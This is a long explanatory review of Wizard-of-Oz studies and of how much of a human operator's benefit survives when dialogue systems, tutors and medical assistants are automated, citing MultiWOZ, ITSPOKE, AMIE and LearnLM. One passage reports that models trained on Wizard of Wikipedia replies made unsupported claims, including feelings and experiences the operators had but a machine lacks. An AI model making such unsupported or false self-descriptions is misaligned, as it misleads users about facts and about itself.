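All these differences between the two policies were significant. Rieser and Lemon report that the reinforcement policy earned almost 18 times more reward with real users, but a ratio means little when one total is negative. Very long lists also dominate the totals. In one conversation, the imitation policy displayed 175 songs and ended with a reward of −6,577. The users' ratings are better evidence, and they were 0.6 to 0.9 points higher for the reinforcement policy on every question.

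The experiment compared the trained policy with a crude copy of the operators. The copy had no upper limit on the length of a list and chose almost at random when to present one. A live operator might have done better than either policy. No operator served the 17 users and there was no control condition, so we can't calculate a headroom or a surviving share. The experiment does show that the logs of mediocre operators can be enough to train a useful system, because the logs also record how users replied and what they liked.

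The simulated user was realistic enough for this purpose. The reinforcement policy's conversations were about as long with real people as in simulation, and earned about as much reward. The imitation policy's conversations were shorter with real people, who tended to mention the most specific detail first, whereas the simulated user gave details in a fixed order. The order of details makes a large difference for a policy that asks many questions.

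### Actions the operator never tried

Rieser and Lemon needed a simulated user partly because a log contains no evidence about actions that nobody took. Suppose that operators in the internet trial always ask a question when the first message is short, and never when it is long:

| Invented log | Asked a question | Advised at once |
|---|---|---|
| Short first message | 48 of 60 solved | never tried |
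| Long first message | never tried | 28 of 40 solved |

An imitation learner will copy the operators. A reinforcement learner that has only this log must estimate the two empty cells without data. If it ignores message length, questions will appear to succeed 80 percent of the time and immediate advice 70 percent, and it may start asking everyone questions. But people who write long messages may already have given the answer.

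Bohus and Rudnicky trained only on calls from the control condition, where RoomLine had chosen among its ten strategies at random. They left out the operator's calls because if Bohus, as the operator, never asked callers to repeat a long utterance, the system could not learn what happens when it does.

Training RoomLine on the operator's decisions would also have made it overestimate how well asking the caller to repeat would work. This strategy worked much better for Bohus, who could hear the caller, than when it was chosen at random, and RoomLine could not hear what he heard. Hiding privileged information from operators therefore makes their logs safer to learn from and the trial fairer.

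Random choices avoid both problems, but they use up data quickly. RoomLine had between 46 and 90 examples of each strategy. Bohus and Rudnicky tried to predict from these examples when each strategy would work, using only signals that RoomLine could detect. Their predictions were better than always guessing the more common result for five strategies, but no signal helped for three others.

They used the operator's calls for a rough test of the learned policy. In the turns where Bohus had made the same choice as the policy would have, RoomLine understood the caller's next turn 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for all the operator's choices, excluding one strategy they had removed from the policy. But they warn that Bohus and the policy may have agreed mainly in the easy cases.

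If researchers know how likely each logged action was, they can estimate the result of a new policy without running it. For a single decision, the standard formula is

estimated outcome = average of (outcome × new policy's probability of the logged action ÷ original probability of that action)

In RoomLine's control condition, the original probability was always 0.1. With an operator, it is usually unknown, and if it is zero for an action that the new policy would take, the log can't support an estimate. Researchers can plan for this before the trial by having the operator draft a question in every session and having software randomly send or withhold it. The log will then contain both actions in every kind of situation, each with a known probability.

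### MultiWOZ

As models grew, researchers wanted far more data than six operators could provide. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist in Cambridge and a clerk at an information centre, covering seven subjects, including hotels, restaurants and trains. In all, 1,249 online workers took part, and several could contribute to the same conversation, each reading the earlier messages before adding to it.

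The worker playing the clerk entered the tourist's wishes into a web form, which searched a database. The form also recorded the dialogue state, so nobody had to label it afterwards. For example, after a request for a cheap hotel in the centre, the state would include a price range and an area.

These records contained many errors. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) reports that some operators entered a user's wish several turns late, forgot to enter it, or put it in the wrong field, such as "Thursday" for a train's departure time. Operators could also type freely in some fields, which led to entries such as "cent" for "centre". Eric and colleagues changed the recorded state in 40 percent of turns. Fewer than 2 percent of the fields were wrong, but a state has more than 30 fields, most of them empty, and one error makes the whole state wrong.

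*MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) made further corrections, changing the state for 17.3 percent of users' messages, and *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021) changed it in more than 41 percent of the turns in version 2.1. Many of the changes in version 2.2 only added other ways of writing the same value, rather than fixing mistakes. Still, an operator who has to reply and fill in a form at the same time is not a reliable annotator. It is safer to automatically record what the operator saw and clicked, and have someone else label the rest later.

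Eric and colleagues trained and tested five models on both the original and the corrected data, and all five scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on the corrected version. The best model got 48.6 percent of states entirely correct on the original data and 45.6 percent on the corrected data. One likely reason is that the corrections added many cases in which the user had no preference, and models often missed these.

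The first model to write the clerk's replies offered a suitable venue or train in 71.3 percent of the test conversations, and in 61.0 percent it also gave all the requested details. It had the operators' record of what the tourist wanted, so it didn't need to work that out. Budzianowski and colleagues do not report how often operators succeeded. The test set contained only conversations in which the operator had completed the task, so comparing the model with a perfect human score would exaggerate the gap between the model and the operators.

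The model's replies also had no effect on later turns. At each turn, it received the human operator's recorded conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. If it asked a useless question, the tourist did not become confused or give up. A policy for asking questions can therefore do well in this kind of test and still fail in a live conversation.

Later scores are hard to interpret as well. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, re-examined 13 systems and found that their published scores weren't comparable, because researchers had prepared the text and calculated success in different ways. People had tested only two of the 13 in whole conversations. Of the 1,000 test conversations, 174 had a goal that also appeared in the data used to develop the systems.

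### Wizard of Wikipedia

Operators in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) only had to be interesting, whereas those in *MultiWOZ* had a task to complete. They chatted about one of 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger, with a partner who played a curious learner. At each turn, the operator saw passages from Wikipedia, clicked on the most relevant sentence or on "no sentence used", and then wrote a reply. The collection has 22,311 conversations and is unusually well suited to imitation learning because it records both the passages each operator saw and the sentence they chose.

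Even so, the best model chose the same sentence as the operator only about a quarter of the time. There were about 61 sentences to choose from, and several may often have been equally good. People then chatted with the models and rated how much they had liked the conversation:

| Average rating out of 5 | Topics in the training data | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 4.13 | 4.34 |
| Best model, which picked replies from the training data | 3.43 | 3.14 |
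| Model that wrote its own replies | 2.92 | 2.93 |

Human partners were the most popular, although their messages had the least in common with the Wikipedia article. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports that two linguists checked 200 of the operators' replies and found that 62 percent contained something the passage shown did not support. About half of the unsupported replies were about the operator's own feelings, opinions or experiences. These may have been true of the operator, but a machine could not truthfully repeat them.

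A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on these conversations made unsupported statements in 81 percent of its replies. The share of replies with no support at all rose from 20 percent in the conversations to 66 percent in the model's output. Another model, designed to stay close to the source, made unsupported statements in 36 percent of its replies. However, 42 percent of its replies were faithful to the passage but unhelpful in the conversation, and many of these just copied the passage.

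The instructions to the operators probably caused much of this. They told the operator to imagine having just met someone and to be engaging, and did not ask them to behave like a machine. In one example from *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the operator surfs, and the operator claims to love it. The researchers hired ten workers to rewrite such replies as a truthful bot might have written them, changing 84.7 percent of the operators' replies in over 5,600 conversations. Telling the operators at the start that they were playing a machine would have cost less. Of 500 edited replies checked, 94.4 percent were faithful to the source, compared with 20.9 percent of the originals. Models trained on the edited conversations were also more faithful, and people rated them as more engaging.

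### Demonstrations for modern assistants

The first widely used chat assistants also learned from people who wrote the assistant's part. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in early 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers or ranked the system's answers. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate the written answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rieser and Lemon had already combined the same three elements, which were examples of good behaviour, a reward estimated from human ratings, and training to increase that reward.

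InstructGPT's contractors mostly answered stored prompts, with no user waiting for the reply. For ChatGPT, released later in 2022, trainers wrote whole conversations and played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. This produces examples of a behaviour quickly but is a poor test of whether the behaviour helps. A trainer who writes a clarifying question and then answers it already knows the answer, whereas a real user might not know it, might misunderstand the question, or might leave.

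By 2025, developers had handed much of this work to models, which write many of the example replies and grade others against written principles. For mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, developers use reinforcement learning, which needs much less human writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, started from a model trained on ordinary text and learned to reason through problems this way without any demonstrations. People still write examples and compare replies, increasingly in fields that need expert knowledge.

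A program can't check in the same way whether a clarifying question was worth asking, because that depends on what the user does next. A language model can play the user far more fluently than Rieser and Lemon's simulated user could, but its answers may be too patient, or include details about its router that most customers wouldn't know. Transcripts of real people talking to an operator are a good way to check for these problems. Before training against a simulated user, a developer can ask it the operators' questions and compare how often it and the real people answer, misunderstand or give up.

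## How much of the human gain survives automation

To measure how much of the gain from a human operator survives automation, researchers have to test the same behaviour with the operator and with software in the operator's place. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman at the University of Pittsburgh did this over several years with a physics tutor that responds to students' uncertainty.

### A tutor that listens for uncertainty

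The tutor, ITSPOKE, takes college students through five mechanics problems, asking questions aloud and replying to each answer. The ordinary version explains the point again after a wrong answer and moves on after a right one. Forbes-Riley and Litman wanted it to explain after a right answer too if the student sounded unsure. For example, the tutor asks what forces act on a man after he lets go of his keys, and a student says "gravity" as if asking a question. The ordinary version says "Right" and asks the next question. Before moving on, the adaptive version adds that gravity is the only force on the man and is also called his weight.

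*Spoken Tutorial Dialogue and the Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2009) describes the human-run version, which 81 students used. A hidden operator listened to each answer and marked whether it was right and whether it was uncertain. The operator replaced speech recognition, language understanding and uncertainty detection, while software still chose and spoke the reply. The stated aim was to test the "upper-bound" performance of adapting to uncertainty, without errors from speech and language software.

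*Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) describes the four conditions of this 2007 trial. One control group got explanations only after wrong answers. Another also got them after a random selection of right answers, which helps to separate the effect of good timing from that of extra teaching. A simple adaptive version explained after wrong answers and after right but uncertain ones. A complex version also changed how it presented the explanation, based on whether the student was right and how sure they sounded. Only students with the simple version learned more than the others.

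Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) believed that *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* was the first study to show that responding to uncertainty can significantly improve learning from a computer tutor. But *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009) shows that the benefit was uneven. Women learned most from the adaptive version they preferred, while men preferred one of the two adaptive versions but did not learn more from either. Students who knew less physics learned most from one version but preferred the other, so a developer who chose by satisfaction would have picked the one that taught them less.

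The operator was also an imperfect judge of uncertainty. In earlier recordings, the operator's agreement with another trained listener was 0.85 for correctness but only 0.62 for uncertainty, measured by kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The operator in the 2007 trial marked 23 percent of answers as uncertain. Two listeners who each marked answers at that rate at random would agree 65 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.62 means that they agree on about 87 percent of answers. Most of that agreement is on answers that neither finds uncertain. When one listener marks an answer as uncertain, the other does so only about 70 percent of the time, and neither knows how the student felt. The trial therefore measured what one trained listener could achieve, and a tutor that detected uncertainty better might have helped students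 more.

### What the automated tutor missed

In 2008, Forbes-Riley and Litman tested a fully automated ITSPOKE with 72 students. A statistical model trained on the human-run sessions now judged uncertainty from the student's voice, the recognised words and the state of the conversation. *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that students did better with the adaptive version than with either of two control versions, but the difference was significant only for a subset of students. The paper identifies noisy detection as a major bottleneck.

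This was hard to foresee from the detector's accuracy. *Using Performance Trajectories to Analyze the Immediate Impact of User State Misclassification* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that the detector classified 80.3 percent of answers correctly. But students sounded uncertain in only about a fifth of their answers, so a detector that never reported uncertainty would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The actual detector found only about 20 percent of the uncertain answers.

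The tutor also had to recognise that an answer was right, which it did for about 80 percent of right answers. If the two kinds of error were independent, only about 16 in every 100 right but uncertain answers received the intended response. The tutor mistook another 20 or so for wrong answers and explained the point anyway, but the control version did the same. The adaptive tutor therefore behaved just like the control for roughly five out of six right but uncertain answers. A small gain under these conditions is weak evidence about how much explaining things helps uncertain students.

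Two further findings support the view that detection was the problem. Students who received a larger share of the intended explanations learned more. When the tutor misjudged a student's certainty, the student was more likely to give a wrong answer confidently on the next turn. Forbes-Riley and Litman consider being confidently wrong the worst state for learning because the student doesn't notice the mistake. Both findings are correlations, and students whose uncertainty is easy to hear may differ in other ways from those who hide it.

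In the same analysis, when the tutor correctly detected uncertainty and explained, students usually still sounded uncertain in their next answer. Those who more often went straight to a confident right answer learned less overall (r = −0.46). A developer who judged the tutor's behaviour by its immediate effect, counting confident next answers as successes, would therefore have rewarded a pattern associated with less learning.

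Some later papers leave out how limited the automated result was. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector* (Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues, 2012), for instance, cites the 2008 trial as showing that automatic detection significantly improves learning, without mentioning that it did so only for some students.

### Calculating a surviving share

A surviving share needs the same outcome measure in the human-run and automated trials. A later pair of ITSPOKE trials comes close. Both used the same tests, with 26 multiple-choice questions before the tutoring and 26 similar ones after it, and both calculated

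learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

A student who goes from 50 to 75 percent has a gain of 50 percent, or half of the possible improvement.

In these trials, the tutor also responded when students seemed disengaged, such as when they answered in a flat voice or sang the answer. It showed a progress chart if the disengaged answer was right and asked an easier question if it was wrong. *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012) tested this with a human operator and 38 students, and *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) with 67 students and no operator.

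| Average learning gain | With an operator | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to uncertainty and disengagement | 58% | 53.2% |
| Responds to uncertainty only | 65% | not in this trial |
| Responds to disengagement only | not in this trial | 51.4% |
| Responds to neither | 38% | 46.6% |

The three automated versions did not differ significantly from one another. For the version with both responses, the headroom was 20 points (58 − 38) and the automated gain over its own control was 6.6 points (53.2 − 46.6), so about a third of the gain survived automation.

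This figure is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the automated gain runs from about −7 to 20 points, so even if the headroom were exactly 20, the surviving share could be anywhere from below 0 to 1. The 38 percent also comes from 21 students in the 2007 trial, and Forbes-Riley and Litman call comparisons with this group tenuous. In 2012, they removed one student with a negative learning gain from each group, which slightly raises the human-run averages.

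The choice of control group matters even more. If the automated tutor is compared with the human-run control group instead of its own, its gain is 53.2 − 38, or 15.2 points, and the surviving share rises to 0.76. The two control groups may have differed because of who took part, the software, or both. An automated tutor that mishears a right answer explains the point again, so students in its control condition sometimes get the extra teaching that the adaptive version is meant to provide. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by randomly assigning users to the operator, the automated system or one shared control condition during the same weeks.

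The averages also hide a large difference between men and women:

| Average learning gain, automated tutor | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to uncertainty and disengagement | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Responds to disengagement only | 62.2% | 40.6% |
| Responds to neither | 38.7% | 54.6% |

Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded only to disengagement than with the control version, which responded to neither disengagement nor uncertainty. Women learned most on average with the control version, though none of the differences was significant. In the 2007 human-run trial, responding to uncertainty had helped only women. The groups were small, with seven men using the version that responded to both. The 2014 trial also had no version that responded only to uncertainty, because the researchers had already compared one with a control in 2008. If the behaviour helps one group and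 does nothing for another, or harms it, saying that a third of the gain survives would be a poor summary.

### Why detection gets harder without the operator

The 2008 detector learned from sessions in which an operator had understood nearly everything students said. To check whether this was a good choice, Drummond and Litman later trained detectors on different sets of answers and tested each on 5,305 answers from 53 students who had used the automated tutor. The scores combine how many of the uncertain and certain answers a detector found with how often it was right, weighting both kinds equally.

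| Training data | Number of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run sessions, 2007 | 6,561 | 53.8% |
| Human-run sessions, 2008 | 1,812 | 56.7% |
| Automated sessions, 2008 | 1,911 | 58.8% |
| Human-run and automated sessions, 2008 | 3,723 | 68.4% |
| All of these | 10,284 | 65.9% |

The automated sessions produced a better detector than the answers from 2007 did, even though there were more than three times as many of those answers. This is partly because the tutoring had changed slightly since 2007. But the automated sessions also produced a detector two points better than the human-run sessions of 2008, which had the same content. Drummond and Litman did not test whether this small difference was significant. They think it arises because an automated tutor's errors affect what happens later in the conversation, and human-run sessions contain no examples of these effects. Combining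 the two kinds of session gave a much larger improvement, which suggests that it is worth collecting a few automated sessions before training the final detector.

Automating the tutor doesn't seem to have made students less engaged overall. They sounded disengaged in 16.2 percent of their answers in the 2008 automated sessions and 17.7 percent in the 2012 human-run ones. But some students did react to the machine's errors. In *When Does Disengagement Correlate with Performance in Spoken Dialog Computer Tutoring?*, Forbes-Riley and Litman describe a student who, after the automated tutor misunderstood an answer, repeated it irritably with exaggerated pronunciation. Another, asked for the numerical value of an acceleration, replied "The speed of the elevator", which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to get a vague answer past the software. A human operator who understands students gives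 them less reason to do either.

Testing the detector on recordings doesn't settle whether it is good enough for a live system. The first automatic disengagement detector was right 83.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than a detector that always reported engagement. Forbes-Riley and colleagues argued that accuracy alone can't show whether a detector is ready. They found that its labels were related to learning in the same way as a human's, which suggested that an automated tutor could significantly improve learning despite its errors. The 2014 trial then found no significant improvement across all students. Such a check takes little work and can rule out a useless detector, but it can't replace a trial in which the system acts on what it detects.

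### A recovery policy learned without an operator

In the RoomLine experiment, the operator showed that well-chosen responses could help callers. Bohus then had another telephone system, Let's Go! Public, learn its own policy from live calls. The system gave out Pittsburgh bus times overnight and received about 50 calls a night.

The system had 11 possible responses when it failed to understand a caller, including asking for a shorter answer, asking the caller to speak more softly, and hanging up. Hand-written rules excluded unreasonable choices. For example, the system could give up only after at least 30 turns and a long run of failures. On average, the rules left about four responses to choose from.

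For each response, a statistical model used information available to the system, such as background noise and the number of words recognised, to estimate the chance that the system would understand the caller's next turn. The system then chose the response with the highest plausible chance of success rather than the highest estimate. This led it to try responses it had little data on, but to stop using them if they kept failing. Suppose asking the caller to repeat has an estimated chance of 50 percent, give or take 5 points, and giving examples of what to say has a chance of 40 percent, give or take 25. The upper limits are 55 and 65 percent, so the system gives examples. If the examples keep failing, their estimate becomes more precise, its upper limit falls below 55 percent, and the system goes back to asking callers to repeat.

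Bohus reports that the system learned a more effective policy in a relatively short time. This doesn't show what share of the operator's gain survived automation, because the operator and the learned policy were tested in different systems, with different callers, tasks and responses. Bohus did use one measure in both, the proportion of failures after which the system understood the caller's next turn. But the operator raised this only from 46.5 to 50.1 percent in RoomLine, which could easily be chance, so the gain is too small and uncertain to calculate a share from. The operator's clearest gains were in other outcomes, such as the number of tasks that non-native speakers completed.

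### Services that began with people

Some companies and researchers have offered human-run assistants to the public or to office workers, and tried to automate them while they were in use. These services predate today's language models, which could write many of the replies that people wrote then. But the services still show which costs remain when software takes over only part of the work.

Facebook opened its assistant M to a small group of people in California in August 2015. Users sent requests through Messenger, and contractors checked or wrote the replies and carried out tasks such as bookings. Facebook closed the service in January 2018, saying that it had started M to learn what people needed and expected from an assistant. According to one unnamed person familiar with the project, cited by *Wired*, M never got beyond 30 percent automation. This is a rough estimate, and it is unclear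 whether it refers to whole requests or individual steps. Facebook did not publish M's costs, but a free service that needs a person for most of its work would be extremely expensive to offer to all of Messenger's users.

Microsoft's Calendar.help had a narrower job, which was to arrange meetings for users who copied it into their emails. At first, human assistants did all the work. The developers then divided common requests into small, fixed steps, such as finding the proposed length of the meeting in a message. Software did the steps it could, and workers did the rest. Unusual requests went to a trained assistant, who could handle them in any way that worked. The service arranged thousands of meetings during a year of use.

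Keeping people available like this changes what is lost when the automation fails. In the automated ITSPOKE, a student whose uncertainty went undetected got no explanation. In Calendar.help, a request that the software couldn't handle still reached a person, so the main loss was time and money, provided that the software detected that it couldn't handle the request. An ITSPOKE detector that misses 80 percent of uncertain answers would not refer those answers to a person.

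In Chorus, a research system that answered questions on any subject, several online workers suggested replies to each message and voted on which to send. In the first month of its public release, 59 people had 320 conversations with it, which cost an average of about five dollars each. Its successor, Evorus, added chatbots that could also suggest replies, reused old answers, and learned to cast some of the votes. In a five-month trial with 80 people and 281 conversations, about 12 percent of the chosen replies were automated, and the cost of each message fell by about a third. The researchers found no loss of quality, but workers still took part, so the trial doesn't show how good the automated part would have been alone.

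Automating most requests can still leave operators with most of the work. Suppose a human-run support service for slow home internet gets 100 messages. Seventy are routine and take an operator four minutes each, and the other 30 are unusual and take 20 minutes each. Automating every routine message removes 70 percent of the requests but only 32 percent of the work (280 of 880 minutes). The unusual messages are also harder to automate, since each kind may come up too rarely to provide many examples or to justify writing a procedure for it.

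Users may also ask for more as they discover what an operator can do. Alexandre Lebrun, who worked on M at Facebook, described people who first asked about the weather, then about restaurants, and eventually wanted M to organise their wedding. The physics students could not ask for more in this way, because ITSPOKE set all the problems. In an open-ended service, a good operator attracts difficult requests that a weaker system would not receive, and the developer must also automate those.

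After automation, the success rate can stay the same even though users get less help. Suppose that users send an operator 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and the operator completes 57 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones, for a success rate of 87 percent. The automated system is poor at hard requests, so users soon stop making most of them. They send it 95 easy requests and five hard ones, and it completes 86 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, which is also 87 percent. The whole human gain seems to have survived, but users now get almost no help with hard requests. To detect this, the developer has to record what people ask for in both conditions and compare success on requests of the same kind.

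## Where machines outperform the human operator

A surviving share can exceed 1 because a trained system can outperform the human operator. It may use signals that people overlook, or learn from more outcomes than any operator has seen. Rieser and Lemon's learned policy did better than a crude imitation of its operators, but they never tested it against the operators themselves. Researchers studying office interruptions compared models with people directly.

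### Predicting when to interrupt

An assistant that offers unrequested help needs to detect when its user is too busy for it. Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003), in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, tested whether office sensors could do this. To avoid building sensors that might turn out to be useless, they had people watch recordings and mark what each sensor would have picked up. The operators in this Wizard-of-Oz study played the sensors, while software made the predictions. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005), in a longer article also called *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, compared those predictions with human judgment.

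The team recorded 602 hours in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked the administrator to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 to 5. In 32 percent of the 672 requests, the administrators gave the least interruptible rating or were too busy to answer. The operators marked 24 kinds of event in the five minutes before each request, such as someone talking or using the phone. Forty observers, mostly students, watched the 15 or 30 seconds before a request and guessed the rating.

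| Correct answers | Human observers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the least interruptible moments | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| Same task, always answering "no" | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Choosing the exact rating from 1 to 5 | 30.7% | 51.5% |
| Same task, always choosing the commonest rating | 29.4% | 32.0% |

The rates for constant answers differ because the observers saw only 587 of the 672 cases, some more often than others. In their introduction, Fogarty and colleagues compare both groups with 68.0 percent, which makes the observers look better than they were. Compared with its own rate, each group improved, the observers by 6.3 points and the model by 14.4.

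The observers had never met the administrators and never learned whether a guess was right. The models trained on hundreds of ratings from the same four administrators, so they could learn what usually went with a rating of 5. The models could also use events from the whole five minutes, although longer clips may not have helped the observers much, since they did no better with 30 seconds than with 15. The observers judged the administrator more interruptible than the administrator did in 50.5 percent of cases and less interruptible in 18.7 percent. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt someone may tend to see that person as available. They add that observers who knew the administrators might have done better.

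The 82.4 percent figure is probably a little too high. The software searched almost 500 measurements for the combination that gave the most accurate model, apparently using the same data it then used to report accuracy. Models built with a less exhaustive search were only about as accurate as the observers. But the search method is unlikely to explain a lead of 21 points on the exact ratings. Even a model using only one simulated sensor, for whether anyone was talking, reached 75.9 percent.

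Human operators did not do significantly better than a constant guess on the five-level version. The recordings contained information about how busy the person was, but the operators had no chance to learn how to use it. A developer who tested only operators might have concluded that nobody can tell from outside how busy someone is, but a null result from operators is weak evidence when success depends on learning from many past outcomes. The test is fairer if operators can first practise with feedback.

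### Clinicians under the same rules as the AI

Recent trials have compared how people and language models handle whole conversations. Google's AMIE is a medical system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In earlier trials with actors as patients, it did about as well as primary care physicians, and better in some respects. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) then tested a version that had to leave all individual medical advice to a supervising physician.

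Actors played 60 patients, each three times. They chatted by text with AMIE, one of 20 early-career physicians, or one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. All three had to collect the patient's history without offering a diagnosis or treatment, then write a case note and a message to the patient. More experienced physicians, who did not know who had written the notes and messages, edited them and decided whether to send each message.

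| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The clinicians could use only typed messages and had the same permitted actions as the AI system, AMIE, which are the kind of restrictions that make a human-run trial fair. But the rule against giving medical advice can be harder for a person to follow. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. AMIE had a separate component that checked each reply for medical advice and could rewrite it up to three times before the patient saw it. The clinicians had no such help and weren't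 trained in the rule or in text consultations.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians and that its results are a poor guide to how they perform in ordinary practice. They add that a good clinician would not ask about every warning sign on the list. The diagnosis scores came from an AI grader, although human raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses. The trial is good evidence that AMIE does this job better than clinicians who haven't trained for it, but much weaker evidence about what clinicians could do after a month of practice.

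### Physicians who edit a model's answers

OpenAI's HealthBench tests single replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* (2025), 262 doctors helped create 5,000 medical conversations and the criteria for judging the next reply. GPT-4.1 grades the replies, and its grades match doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades match each other.

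OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, either alone or by improving a model's answer. Physicians working alone scored lowest, but their edits improved the answers of models from September 2024. By April 2025, the unedited answers of OpenAI's newer models scored higher than the physicians' replies. Digital Health Insights is more cautious, saying only that the physicians' replies were no longer significantly better than the models'. In either account, the physicians' measurable improvement had disappeared seven months later. A developer who had taken the edited answers as the best a model could do would have set the limit too low.

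OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. The physicians may have known the right answer but left out details that the criteria reward. HealthBench also doesn't measure whether patients understand the reply or act on it, and the Oxford trial found the largest losses there.

### Tutors and LearnLM in the classroom

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five UK secondary schools that measured what students could do after tutoring. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's online maths lessons. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong either received a written hint or chatted with a tutor. Software randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted.

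| Students who then answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

With the written hint as the control condition, LearnLM's surviving share is 27.6 ÷ 25.8, or 1.07, for the second attempt. For the next unit it is 10.0 ÷ 4.5, or 2.2, but this figure is unreliable because the headroom is so small. The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and the human tutors has a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have had no advantage.

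These results also come from a model and a person working together. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, and if they used these when working alone, the trial would understate the difference. The LearnLM Team notes this problem and adds that a trial that switches tutors from one chat to the next can't show the effects of working with either one for months.

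### Was the human side at a disadvantage?

Unfamiliar text chat is the most obvious handicap for people in these comparisons. Two studies from 2026 let them work more naturally. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Human tutors taught by live video, while 13 AI tutors taught by text without a supervisor. A control group watched unrelated videos. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question test before and after the hour.

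Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 percent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. AI tutoring therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of human tutoring (6.15 ÷ 6.73). Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because the interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is wide for a benefit of less than 7 points, but the interval suggests that AI tutoring lost at most about a third of the benefit.

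AI and human tutoring were equivalent by this standard in maths, but the study could not establish equivalence in the verbal section, where the human tutors' average gain was higher than that of any AI tutor. The best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven narrower topics, but picking the best of 13 AI tutors after seeing the results favours the machines, just as picking the best of six operators inflates a human ceiling. The statistical test also had very few effective degrees of freedom (1.59), probably because a small number of human tutors taught many of the sessions. The results may therefore reflect those tutors more than human tutors in general.

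A larger LearnLM trial in 2026, with 1,423 students, can't show whether AI outperforms human tutors. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists it among studies that compared AI with no AI, a list that excludes comparisons with human tutors.

Physicians also did better in their usual setting. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 real patients chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. Ninety-eight then saw a clinician in person or by video. Three physicians rated each pair of diagnosis lists and treatment plans without being told which came from AMIE. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical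 and cost-effective.

AMIE's clear lead over clinicians in simulated text chats therefore did not appear in this clinic. But the clinicians' results were not independent of AMIE's, because the clinicians received its conversation and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 57 percent of the cases where they reported reading this material, they thought it might have changed what they did. They could also examine patients at in-person appointments, whereas AMIE had no access to the clinic's records. The study shows that AMIE can prepare a patient for an appointment, but a fair comparison would need clinicians who had not seen its output.

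Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the physicians' lower scores on written answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results from HealthBench Professional, a harder test that OpenAI released in 2026. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version set up for clinical work. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the physicians at 43.8, and Grok 4.20 scored only 36.1. These results call for caution because OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it. However, about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models than for people.

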